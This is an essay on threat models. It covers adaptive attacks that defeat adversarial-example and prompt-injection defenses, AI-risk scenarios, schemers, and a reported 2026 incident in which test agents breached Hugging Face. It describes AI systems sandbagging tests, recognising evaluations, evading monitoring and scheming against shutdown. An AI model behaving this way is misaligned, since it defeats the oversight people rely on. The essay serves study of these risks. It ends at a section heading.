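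Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, hold that every proposed defense needs a threat model that gives the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, they write, a defense is often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". If someone attacking an image classifier may change anything, he can replace a photo of a cat with one of a dog, and every defense fails. If the designers never specify what he may change, they can dismiss any successful attack as one they never meant to stop. Critics must also respect the limit, because an attack that changes the image by more than the permitted amount, ε, may be informative but doesn't break the defense.

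Following Kerckhoffs' principle, Carlini and colleagues want researchers to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. In 2025 NIST published a taxonomy that classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, the type of AI system, and the stage at which the attacker interferes, such as training.

### What happened when other people attacked

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, retested nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers had claimed that each defense resisted an attacker with full knowledge of the system. The new attacks stayed within the limits stated in each paper, and they defeated six defenses completely and one partly. Four of the six classified none of the altered images correctly, and the other two classified 5% and 9% correctly.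 The partly defeated defense classified 55% correctly.

The other two defenses had been trained on adversarial examples. One got 15% of the altered images right, although the permitted changes were only about half as large as in most of the other tests on similar pictures. The other got 47%, which did not contradict its designers' claims. The critics' methods could therefore confirm a claim's limits as well as refute it. The critics also tested every defense of this type at the conference, except those with mathematical guarantees, so they can't have picked only the weak ones.

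The designers of later defenses tried to attack their own work first. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen defenses that had been tested this way, all from ICLR and two other major conferences. People who spend months building a defense may not be the best people to break it, even when they describe the attacker correctly. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that these attacks could not be automated, because each defense required a different one.

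Language models face two similar threats. In a *jailbreak*, the user tries to make the model do something its developer forbids. In a *prompt injection*, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an e-mail. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 defenses against these attacks. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but in the retest the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. For one defense, MetaSecAlign, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.

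Two defenses did somewhat better. PIGuard let through 71% of attacks, and MELON let through 76% when the attacker didn't know how it worked and 95% when he did. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants, who together succeeded on every case in a selected set, while an automated search succeeded on 69%.

These results don't necessarily make the original reports false. Many designers had tested their defenses against a fixed list of known attacks, and those measurements may be accurate. Someone attacking a language model can also usually write whatever he likes, so his limits are less clear than ε. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how much effort it took. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a similar retest as harder than the original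 tests and "not a correction" of them. It is a mistake, however, to treat a low score on a fixed list as evidence about an attacker who adapts.

### Who did the defender resist?

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defenses that stopped most attacks in fixed tests, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the fixed tests covered 420 cases and the adaptive tests covered only 40, all known to be vulnerable. In *PIArena* (2026), defenses that worked on one set of tests often failed on others.

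In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts against nine arrangements of defenses. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defense that held was ordinary program code that checked the model's answers before the user saw them. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

If those attacks were independent random samples, the true leak rate would probably be below 3/15,000, or 0.02%. But an attacker doesn't sample at random, and one new attack could work every time. A filter on answers also wouldn't stop an attacker who wants the model to delete files rather than reveal a secret. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) treats as an open question whether defenses that control a model's actions from outside can withstand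 a strong adaptive attacker.

By late 2026, attacks that people had written for a public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested whether this meant that the problem was solved. At Google DeepMind, they had 16 cooperating AI agents try to trick a model into one unrelated action in each of 100 invented scenarios. The table gives the share of scenarios in which two defending models resisted every attempt:

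| Attacking model | Attempts | Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted | Gemini 4 Argon resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 150 | 76% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 77% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 | 73% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 34% | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 10% | 66% |

Someone who tested Gemini 4 Argon with only the three weaker attackers would have reported perfect resistance. That result would have been true of those attackers, but it would not have predicted what happened with a stronger attacker or a larger budget. The figures don't measure the security of Google's products, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections outside the model. They also made most of the requested actions harmless, so a model that refuses only dangerous requests would do badly in these tests.

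A claim that a model resists 150 attempts by Gemini 3.8 Flash can stay true while becoming less useful each time somebody releases a better attacker. A developer who cites such a result in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting) therefore needs to give the attacker, the budget and the date.

### A precise attacker may not be a real one

In 2018 Justin Gilmer and four colleagues objected that the usual limit on image changes doesn't describe any real attacker. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign has no reason to make invisible changes to the image when he can cover the sign or knock it over. Carlini and colleagues concede that the limit matches real threats poorly, but they defend it because it is well defined and because a system that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker.

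Limiting how much an attacker can change an input makes a security claim testable. Tests within that limit are good for finding weak defenses, but passing them is much weaker evidence that a defense is strong. Athalye and colleagues note that training against one kind of small change gives only limited protection when distance is measured another way. A buyer also has to ask whether anyone would attack within the limit.

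A security test is too easy if the attacker it assumes is too weak. René Mayrhofer, Vishwath Mohan and Stephan Sigg surveyed research on how phones recognize their owners and found that it often relied on weak adversary models, which made the methods look more secure than they were. Suppose a phone unlocks when it detects its owner's way of walking. If researchers test it only with strangers who walk normally, they won't learn whether it keeps out a thief who has practiced the owner's walk.

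Assuming a stronger attacker than anyone expects to meet may not make a system secure, because a real attacker can use an ability the designer forgot. In most engineering, assuming harsher conditions than expected errs on the safe side, since a bridge built for trucks heavier than any on the road will hold the real ones. Gruss argues in the lecture slides *Every Threat Model is Wrong* that this is "only true as long as there is no adversary". For example, a cryptographer may assume an attacker who can decrypt almost any message he likes and still lose the key to someone who measures how long the computer takes.

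Gruss gives an example from cloud computing, where some processors are meant to protect a customer's programs even from whoever controls the machine. A program on such a processor checks a six-digit login code one digit at a time and stops at the first wrong digit. An attacker who can see how far the check gets can work out each digit in at most ten guesses, and so the whole code in at most 60 guesses instead of 1,000,000.

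According to Gruss, vendors answer such findings with "not part of our threat model", a reply he calls almost nonsensical because the attack works anyway. That goes too far as a general rule, because if a vendor can't exclude anything, every successful attack refutes its security claim, and customers can't tell a flawed product from one that failed under an attack no product could be expected to withstand. But Gruss is right that an exclusion doesn't help a customer whose login code has been stolen. He proposes separating the threats a designer aims to stop from those that nobody yet knows how to handle. If a processor vendor published both lists, customers could still hold it to the first, and they would know from the second to rewrite the program that checks their codes.

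## What does "threat model" mean in writing about AI risk?

When processor vendors say an attack is "not part of our threat model," they are using the phrase in its security sense, as a limit on what a design must withstand. People who write about AI risk usually use it to mean an account of how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. If such an account leaves out a particular catastrophe, that means only that the writer was describing a different one.

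Security engineers use their kind of threat model to decide whether a design has failed, while AI researchers mostly use theirs to decide what to work on.

### A development model and a risk model

In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, slides from his time at DeepMind, Rohin Shah divides a threat model into two parts. The *development model* describes how people build AGI (loosely, a powerful AI system). The *risk model* describes how that system causes an existential catastrophe, one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

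Many accounts of AI risk give only one half of a threat model. An old argument concerns a utility maximizer, a machine that always chooses the plan that scores highest on some fixed measure. Power, resources and survival help with almost any measure, so the machine has a reason to take them from people. This is a risk model, and it suggests remedies, such as building machines that maximize less hard. But it doesn't explain how anyone would build such a machine. Shah's slides give only a shrug emoticon for how likely AGI is to be a utility maximizer.

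Language models have the opposite problem. Shah finds it plausible that training on text could produce AGI, but a description of the training doesn't explain what the danger would be. He again has no answer to what would prevent it.

He also wants both halves to describe the same system. A proof that utility maximizers are dangerous and a chart of improving language models together form a threat model only if advanced language models behave like utility maximizers.

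Shah's own account has both halves. Developers train neural networks on many tasks, and the networks acquire general skills. He thought AGI would more likely than not arise from this kind of training. When the world later changes, for example because of a pandemic, the AI system adapts and remains highly effective but no longer does what people want. His remedies include looking inside the network to check which concepts it has learned, and having the system fall back on a safe routine when conditions are unfamiliar.

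### The same phrase in one conversation

In spring 2021 Paul Christiano, who was setting up the Alignment Research Center, held an online *AMA*. Neel Nanda asked him why people had written so little about "concrete threat models for how AI leads to existential catastrophes". Christiano replied that he thought of a threat model as "a model of the space of threats" that everyone can make for themselves, not as an item on a short list.

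Shah explained that he and Nanda both divided up the possible threats and called each piece a threat model. He compared this to security, where a designer picks one set of capabilities that an attacker might have. He doubted the comparison, though, because a security designer may hope to choose a threat model that includes every threat expected in reality.

In his next reply, Christiano gave a hacking example in which the threat would be a particular team of hackers with a particular motive. The threat model would be that they might have one or two zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers), want to steal information or knock a service offline, and have an accomplice inside the company without administrator privileges. This is close to an adversary model, since it covers goals, capabilities and access, including the insider's limits.

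Shah was right to doubt the comparison. A security claim covers every attack by an attacker within the stated limits, so one successful attack refutes it. Someone who tells a catastrophe story claims only that things can go wrong in at least one way. A mistake refutes that particular story, but the catastrophe may still happen in another way.

### Ten accounts compared

In November 2022, Zachary Kenton, Shah and colleagues on DeepMind's AGI safety team compared ten accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. They assessed each one in *Threat Model Literature Review* and summarized the results in *Clarifying AI X-risk*.

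They sorted the accounts by technical cause and by the path to catastrophe. One cause is *specification gaming*, in which training rewards the wrong behavior. For example, a system rewarded for making money might learn to manipulate markets illegally. The other is *goal misgeneralization*, in which the system meets situations unlike its training and competently pursues a goal nobody intended. The catastrophe comes either from a misaligned system that seeks power or from many interacting systems that people depend on and can't easily switch off.

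| Number of accounts | Specification gaming | Both causes | Goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned system seeks power | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Many systems interact | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Eight of the ten accounts involve power-seeking, and five of those combine both causes. The DeepMind team's own consensus account belongs in the same group. Its researchers concluded that people in the field agree more than their arguments suggest, but still disagree about how hard alignment is and what would count as solving it.

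This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The team chose the most popular writings in which the main source of risk was technical, and left out catastrophes that come from people's poor decisions about how to use AI. The writers had presumably read one another's work. And the team reached its consensus by asking which account was most likely if misaligned AI caused a catastrophe, so the agreement doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is.

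Ajeya Cotra's account, the closest to the team's own, is an example of a complete story. A company in a hurry trains a model called Alex on many tasks, using human ratings and only basic precautions. Alex works out that it is in training and what its evaluators like to see, so it behaves well while they are in control. The company later runs many copies of Alex to do research, people lose control, and Alex takes power. The *Threat Model Literature Review* praises Cotra for stating her assumptions clearly. It faults Joe Carlsmith's report, which breaks the argument for catastrophe into six claims, for lacking a development model, which makes it hard to come up with concrete research questions.

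In the comments on the DeepMind post, one reader objected that the team had added deliberate deception and power-seeking to its story when a disaster could happen without either. A member of the team replied that the story with the fewest assumptions is "doom happens", which is no use to anyone. A good detail should be true of most of the likely catastrophes and give researchers something to work on. If an AI deceives people deliberately, for example, researchers can try to extract what it knows about its own deception.

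### Human attackers in developers' frameworks

In their safety frameworks, AI companies describe which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. There, they use "threat model" in a third, mixed sense, often to mean a description of a human attacker and the chain of events leading from the attacker's actions to a disaster.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a definition, apparently Meta's, of threat modeling as "a structured process of identifying how different threat actors could leverage frontier AI" to produce catastrophic outcomes. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (current version April 2025), a threat model "identifies the risks of severe harm and sets thresholds we can measure". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California and EU law, is closer to Shah's usage, referring to "threat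 models through which these systemic risks may develop or materialize".

The second OpenAI document counts a harm as severe if, for example, a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It then describes tiers of capability for each type of risk. The upper two tiers show how the human attacker comes and goes:

| Risk | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
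| Cyberattack | The model helps small organizations attack on a larger scale | Given only a general goal, the model carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets |
| Biological or chemical weapons | The model helps novices make known threats | The model helps experts create new ones, or makes one without human help |
| Loss of control | The model works at an expert's level and reliably evades detection | The model outperforms the best experts, and monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control |

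A novice here is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so the tier describes the attacker's skill. It doesn't specify the attacker's budget, how many tries the attacker gets, or which attackers the safeguards are not meant to stop. The last row has no human attacker, and OpenAI calls most of that row exploratory.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) argues that analyses based on capabilities often miss how attackers behave, what they target and the exact path to harm. It proposes breaking each scenario into steps and estimating a number for each step. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 ransomware attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected loss is $10 million. If AI doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the loss rises to $30 million. The calculation shows which step matters most, but somebody has to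 estimate the two AI figures because records of past attacks don't contain them.

### One risk written both ways

In Shah's form, a threat model for a chatbot helping someone make a biological weapon might run as follows. In the development model, a company trains a model on scientific text until it can troubleshoot experiments as well as a specialist, then sells access to the public. In the risk model, a man with a little biology training who wants to kill people asks the chatbot for help. It helps him solve a problem that would have made him give up, and he grows a known pathogen and releases it.

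A security engineer might instead write the following, with invented figures:

- **Attacker:** one person with basic biology training, $10,000 and six months
- **Access:** the public website, through up to 50 accounts, with any jailbreak he can find or invent
- **Breach:** any answer that outside biologists judge to be substantial help with a pathogen on an agreed list
- **Out of scope:** trained virologists, governments, and anyone with a stolen copy of the model

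The company can test the engineer's version by hiring people, giving them the money and the accounts, and seeing whether they get such an answer. It can't test the story this way, because the story includes no budget and no definition of a breach.

However, the engineer's version doesn't explain why anyone should worry. It leaves out how many such people exist, whether they could obtain the materials, whether the chatbot gives them anything they couldn't find in a library, and how many victims there might be. A company could pass the test and still have done very little about biological weapons if it declared the dangerous people out of scope.

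Assuming a different attacker can reverse the policy a threat model supports. In a talk called *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo says people usually imagine terrorists building bioweapons with freely available models, which is an argument against releasing such models. He thinks military programs probably build most of the worst bioweapons. Those programs will have AI whether or not anyone releases a model, so open release might mainly help the people defending against them. Ngo also wants to drop the usual distinction between people misusing AI and AI acting on its own. He would group both as "misaligned coalitions" of humans and AIs that try to seize power illegitimately, whether humans or AIs are in charge.

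### Mistaking a story for a boundary

Suppose the company reads its own story, trains the chatbot to refuse amateurs who ask about growing that pathogen, and announces that it has addressed its threat model. In the security sense, that would mean the chatbot withstands everything the man could try, but the company has blocked only one route. An attack tree makes the mistake obvious, because the story is a single branch under an OR node and the man can take another. He could split his question into harmless-looking parts or claim to be a vaccine researcher.

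The framework that appears to be Meta's takes a partial precaution against this. It acknowledges that the route to a catastrophe is often very complex and tests whether a model can "uniquely enable" an essential part of it. If every route passes through that part, blocking it blocks them all. But the company has to show that the part is essential, and a convincing account of one route isn't enough to do so.

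The opposite mistake is to treat a danger as unlikely because nobody has written a convincing story about it. Christiano gave several reasons why such stories are scarce. They take a long time to write, anything concrete is almost certain to be wrong, and it is demoralizing to publish something that a better-informed reader will immediately see is incoherent. None of these reasons affects whether the danger is real. Similarly, the DeepMind team described the two zeros in its table as possible gaps in the literature and hoped somebody would fill them.

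Readers can make the same mistake with a numerical estimate. Carlsmith assigned a probability to each of his six claims and got about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. This covers only catastrophes in which all six claims hold, not the total risk from misaligned AI. Carlsmith treated the 5% as a lower bound and would have added a couple of percentage points for catastrophes in which some of the claims fail.

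OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework had a category for "unknown unknowns", meaning dangers nobody had identified yet. The 2025 version dropped it. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, criticizes OpenAI for now planning to revise the framework once such dangers become known, though the category was meant to prepare for them beforehand. The criticism is fair, although a company can't test a model for a danger that nobody has described. It can still leave a margin for error, limit what its models can reach, and monitor them for behavior that doesn't match any known threat.

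That kind of monitoring was missing in July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports OpenAI's admission that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Anthropic then found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations. OpenAI's governance framework describes cyber risk mainly as AI helping "malicious actors", though it also mentions models that evade their developer's controls, under loss of control. A safeguard that looks only for malicious customers would not have caught OpenAI's agents.

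*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another critical response to the 2025 version, asks OpenAI to say which threats and actors it plans to withstand and which it doesn't. Anthropic did this for theft of its model weights when it excluded state programs that specifically target the company. A developer would find it harder to write such a list for its own models, if a misaligned AI counts as an attacker at all.

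## Is a misaligned AI an attacker at all?

A misaligned AI exists only if somebody builds it, unlike a bank's thieves, who exist whether or not the bank opens. So people who agree about how dangerous such an AI would be can still disagree about whether its developers should think like security engineers while training it.

### A search that finds the gaps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of those who expect advanced AI to kill everyone, thinks engineers should treat a misaligned AI as an attacker. He thinks of an AI system as a search through possible plans for one that completes its task. *Non-adversarial principle*, a page on Arbital, a wiki he wrote for, gives the example of a machine that fetches coffee. The machine can't fetch coffee while it is off, so even if nobody designed it to want to survive, a thorough search for ways to fetch coffee will also find ways to stop people from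 switching the machine off.

Designers can add a rule against this, but the search may find a way around it:

| Designers make the machine want | A plan that still gets the coffee |
|---|---|
| A shutdown button to exist | Keep the button and make sure nobody presses it |
| People to press the button whenever they wish | Influence people so that they never wish to |
| To shut down once someone presses it | Build a second machine to fetch the coffee |

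Schneier's thief does much the same when he switches to threats after the safe's owner makes bribery expensive. Yudkowsky warns that after any mistake there may be "powerful cognitive processes seeking out flaws and loopholes" in the safety measures. The warning appears in a list of key claims quoted in the comments on the 2019 post *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*.

### Why build the attacker?

Yudkowsky wants designers to rely on containment only as a fallback. Under the non-adversarial principle, they should build the AI so that it never comes into conflict with people. If an AI isn't ready for the Internet, its designers should first try to build one that wouldn't go online even if it had a connection. Then they should leave it disconnected anyway, as engineers put a concrete shell around a reactor they don't expect to melt down.

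Relying on a wall to contain the AI means running a search for escape routes and hoping it finds none. People already know that an isolated computer might send radio signals by timing its memory accesses, but designers can't rule out routes they haven't imagined. In a passage quoted under *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, Yudkowsky adapts Schneier's remark about security that stops your little brother and security that stops major governments. He adds a third kind, which would stop a superintelligence, and doesn't want anyone to depend on it.

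Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* gives two ways to avoid running a hostile search. Designers can align the system well enough that they don't mind if its searches succeed, or they can keep it from searching in areas where they haven't aligned it.

So Yudkowsky's two claims are compatible. If a strong search reliably finds gaps, nobody should run one that has a reason to look for them. A commenter on the 2019 post thinks most of the difficulty of alignment is in building a system that never becomes a powerful adversary, and that developers need a security engineer's paranoia to do it. *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* (Yudkowsky, 2017) asks designers to check whether each proposed safety measure would set the AI against its programmers. How to satisfy this principle is still a major open problem, as the coffee machine example shows.

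If the argument is right, a capable system will tend to find another loophole nearby when developers close one. The argument would lose support if capable systems understood a loophole, could benefit from it, and left it alone without being specifically trained to. However, Yudkowsky also holds that these problems don't appear in the same form in today's systems, so he can discount a well-behaved chatbot. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. They have a stake in this, since their critics say their work will destroy the world, but their complaint is fair. If Yudkowsky's supporters treat the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as evidence for his argument, they should also accept good behavior by equally capable systems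 as evidence against it.

### Training doesn't think back

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5%, thinks security is the wrong model for training an AI to have good values. Pope (2023) argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that such training has no adversary. A defense that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it, as they did to the prompt-injection defenses described earlier. But gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network during training, doesn't adapt to defeat the developers' methods. A training method that produces good values 99% of the time should work about as well next time, so Pope considers it very close to a full solution.

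Pope does see adversaries elsewhere, such as users who write prompts to make ChatGPT misbehave. But ChatGPT doesn't steer ordinary conversations toward its own weak points. He doesn't expect any system to withstand every input, since enough pain or starvation could make any person act badly. He cares more about whether a system moves toward or away from the inputs that would corrupt it.

Pope also argues that neural networks tolerate changes that would ruin a secure system. Swapping two nearby layers of a network does little damage, while swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually produces nonsense or a security flaw. This is his weaker argument, because it shows only that networks survive random changes. The image classifiers described earlier also survived random changes, but they failed when somebody searched for the worst change.

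In the comments, a reader replied that the difference between software engineering and computer security is whether the system is "thinking back". Pope answered that the laws governing training don't think back, but that a misaligned AI would, and that security reasoning would then be appropriate. The reader agreed but argued that developers need a security mindset earlier, while choosing the training data and reward, before any adversary exists. Training searches for a program that scores well on that data and reward, and the reader thought most choices would produce a misaligned one. Yudkowsky has also treated gradient descent as neutral, but expects it to leave strange flaws in what a network learns, like those that adversarial examples expose.

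Pope thinks developers have already made enormous progress on choosing well. For example, a network trained on a lot of text becomes less likely to exploit an accidental shortcut in a small set of examples and more likely to infer the intended rule. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how many ways of training an AI lead to a misaligned one, which is partly an empirical question.

They also need to ask whether anyone could undo a failure. Pope's 99% is the chance of success for a single use. If a company trained 50 models this way and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one misaligned AI would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. A commenter on *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* argued that nothing works against the developers' precautions at first, but a random failure can produce an adversary, which is then hard to correct. Developers would therefore need very low failure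 rates even though nobody is hunting for their mistakes. That seems to describe training better than either "adversarial" or "safe at 99%".

Pope's case would get stronger if the same training methods kept working as models became more capable, and weaker if a model recognized that it was in training and behaved well to protect aims its developers would otherwise have removed. The training method would then face an opponent. Christiano, quoted in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, described how this could start. A system that seeks influence would score well in training, because that is a good way to get influence. He said he didn't know how often training would produce such systems.

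### Who supplies the bad input?

The optimizer that trains a model can exploit flaws as an attacker would. Developers often train a model against an overseer, such as a second network that imitates human ratings. Training pushes the model toward whatever the overseer scores highly, including answers it rates too highly by mistake. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the "adversary" in such a case might be a relatively stupid process like gradient descent.

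Christiano's approach doesn't depend on where the bad input comes from. In 2018 he argued that good average performance isn't enough for a system whose failures could be quick and irreversible, and that such a system must never fail too badly on any input. He distinguished *benign* failures, in which a system performs poorly on something unfamiliar, from *malign* ones, in which it competently pursues an unintended goal. He thought designers might be able to eliminate malign failures even in the worst case, but that eliminating all benign ones was probably neither possible nor necessary.

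One of his methods is to train an adversary that searches for catastrophic inputs, then retrain the system on whatever it finds. To illustrate the method's limits, he supposes that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The adversary would then find 15 failures in a day but only 23 in a year, and the outside world, which is far more complex than any training procedure, would eventually produce some of the others. Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors* similarly argues for planning as if errors will come at the worst moment, because designers can say little about when errors will occur, and a proof that ignored the worst moment would need extra assumptions that nobody knows how to justify.

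Christiano also preferred to measure how hard a bad input is to find rather than how rare it is. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a message contains a particular string of 40 random characters. Ordinary users will never type it, so the failure rate is practically zero. But an attacker who learns the string can trigger the failure every time, and so can the model itself, if it has a reason to produce the string as part of a plan.

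As with the image-classifier defenses, a single catastrophic input can refute a claim to meet this standard, but no finite search can confirm it. A reader of Christiano's post doubted that developers could ever know they had met it. It would count in favor of the approach if each round of retraining made the next malign failure much harder to find, and against it if testers kept finding new failures with the same effort.

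### Four ways to spoil a measure

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes unreliable when people use it as a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four causes, and only one of them involves an adversary:

- *Regressional.* A developer picks the highest-rated of many answers, and each rating is the answer's quality plus a random error. The winner usually has a lucky error too. If quality and error follow bell curves of equal width, an answer rated 40 points above average is really only about 20 points better.
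- *Extremal.* A wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Someone who learned in ordinary weather how its readings relate to damage will underestimate a storm.
- *Causal.* A company uses measured wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and then builds so many that they slow the wind.
- *Adversarial.* In a story from colonial India, possibly a legend, the British paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill and collect the money.

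An AI could do great damage without being an adversary or trying to fool anyone, by choosing whatever scores highest on an imperfect measure of its goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the case in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, choosing an option with a higher score still helps, though less than it seems to. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, then among the top scores, a higher score goes with a worse result.

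Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial category has two parts. In the first, illustrated by the cobra story, the authorities created the breeders' incentive. In the second, *adversarial misalignment*, the agent already has a different goal and exploits how its overseer chooses. Suppose an AI proposes 100 plans to a manager who tends to approve flattering ones. Fifty plans are flattering and give the AI more computing power, and the other 50 are blunt and don't. The list looks balanced because only half the plans help the AI, but if the manager approves the 50 most flattering, all the approved plans give the AI more computing power.

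This kind of failure requires the agent to know or guess how the overseer chooses, so developers could test for it by secretly replacing the measure with one of similar quality. Random errors would do about as much harm as before, while an adversary relying on the old measure would do worse until it worked out the new one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of what happens when a model optimizes too hard against an imitation of human ratings, left out adversarial failures because its models weren't powerful enough to cause them. It cautions that its formulas may break down when models become capable of manipulating the measure. A sudden departure from such formulas would be a reason to suspect an adversary, though not proof of one.

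### Does it matter who is in charge?

Ngo thinks that people defending against a "misaligned coalition" usually don't need to know whether its humans or its AIs are in charge. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), he argued that misuse and misalignment will look alike once AI systems act as agents. After a person misusing an agent has given it an aim, it may behave exactly like an agent that chose the same aim by itself.

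He points out that the defenses overlap too:

| Misuse by people | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|
| Monitoring users | Monitoring the AI |
| Finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody planted | Finding an AI that behaves well until conditions change |
| Stopping a person's jailbreak | Stopping one AI from sending another a message that makes it misbehave |

Ngo thinks the coalition's size and position matter more than who leads it. A misaligned AI on a server in the Bahamas is a different threat from one that a company has deployed to a million people, or one that a major military uses widely. People who worry about small groups tend to fear AI that is too widely available, while people who worry about large groups tend to fear AI controlled by too few people. Ngo hopes a common description will keep the two camps from splitting AI safety.

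The proposal fits security practice well, because an adversary model can describe a coalition's capabilities and access before anyone knows who leads it. Researchers could test the technical half by building detectors using deliberately planted backdoors, then trying them on models that became misaligned on their own. If the detectors worked on both, one set of defenses might be enough, but if they caught only the planted backdoors, developers would have to treat the two problems separately.

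It is harder to use the same methods to prevent attacks by humans and by misaligned AIs. Under the non-adversarial principle, developers should build an AI that doesn't want to defeat them, but they can't choose what a terrorist wants. The response to an attack also depends on who started it. If a customer directed the agent, the company can close the account and call the police. If the agent acted on aims it acquired in training, closing the account does nothing about the other copies of the model.

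## Can a misaligned AI's goals, knowledge and capabilities be specified?

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) list nation-states, insiders, terrorist organizations and misaligned AI agents as attackers who might secretly alter an advanced AI model. In the most sophisticated attack they describe, the altered model schemes on behalf of whoever altered it. They think current models lack the awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme this way but may soon have them.

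Defenders can describe spies, insiders and terrorists partly from past cases, but for a misaligned AI they have to rely mostly on tests and arguments, along with a few recent incidents. An adversary model for a misaligned AI has the same parts as one for a burglar, except that the developer also has to specify how many copies of the AI are running.

### What would it want?

In a 2023 report, Joe Carlsmith described a "schemer" as an AI that behaves well in training because it expects good behavior to bring it power later. A schemer must understand that it is a model in training, care about what happens after the training episode ends, and seek high scores to gain power for itself or other AIs. A model that only wants a high score might cheat when it could, but it would have no reason to wait for a later opportunity. Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 25% that ordinary training methods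 would produce a schemer, assuming the model is goal-directed and sophisticated enough to scheme.

Saying that a misaligned AI would seek power describes its strategy but leaves its final aim open, because power helps with almost any aim. Developers can't yet reliably read a model's aims from its network. Asking the model doesn't help, since a scheming model would give the same answers as an honest one. Testers sometimes write a hidden goal into a model's instructions and watch what it does. This shows how the model pursues a goal it was given, but not which goals it acquired in training.

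Designers of Byzantine protocols avoid the question by allowing a faulty computer to do anything. AI developers can do much the same by assuming that the model has whatever goals would lead to the most damage, and then asking what it could achieve. Under this assumption, two equally capable models look equally dangerous even if one company trained its model with great care, so the analysis doesn't account for the kind of training that Pope considers close to a full solution.

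### What would it know?

Researchers call a model's knowledge of its own circumstances *situational awareness*. It includes knowing that it is an AI, whether it is in a test or in real use, and who checks its work. In 2025 Joe Needham and four colleagues gave models records of AI conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked which were tests. Given one randomly chosen record of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. The human comparison group scored 92%, and guessing would score 50%.

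A model that can recognize a test can behave differently during it, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence than it looks. Developers can follow Kerckhoffs' principle and assume that the model knows how they test it.

### What could it do?

Testers can measure a human attacker's skill by hiring somebody similar. When they test a model, a low score may mean only that they failed to bring out what it can do, for example because they gave it too little time or the wrong tools. This problem is called *under-elicitation*.

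The model may also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In 2024 Apollo Research had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read a document suggesting that its developers would remove its arithmetic skill if it scored well, then gave it arithmetic problems. Its accuracy fell from 99% to about a third.

A correct measurement soon goes out of date, because developers keep making models more capable. Human experts may also stop being a useful benchmark. A developer who claims that a model is worse at hiding its actions than the best human experts can hire experts for comparison. Once a model is better than all of them, no one can demonstrate what it might do. Few of RAND's experts had seen even a top state operation, and nobody has experience of an attacker more skilled than every human.

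### What could it reach, and with how many copies?

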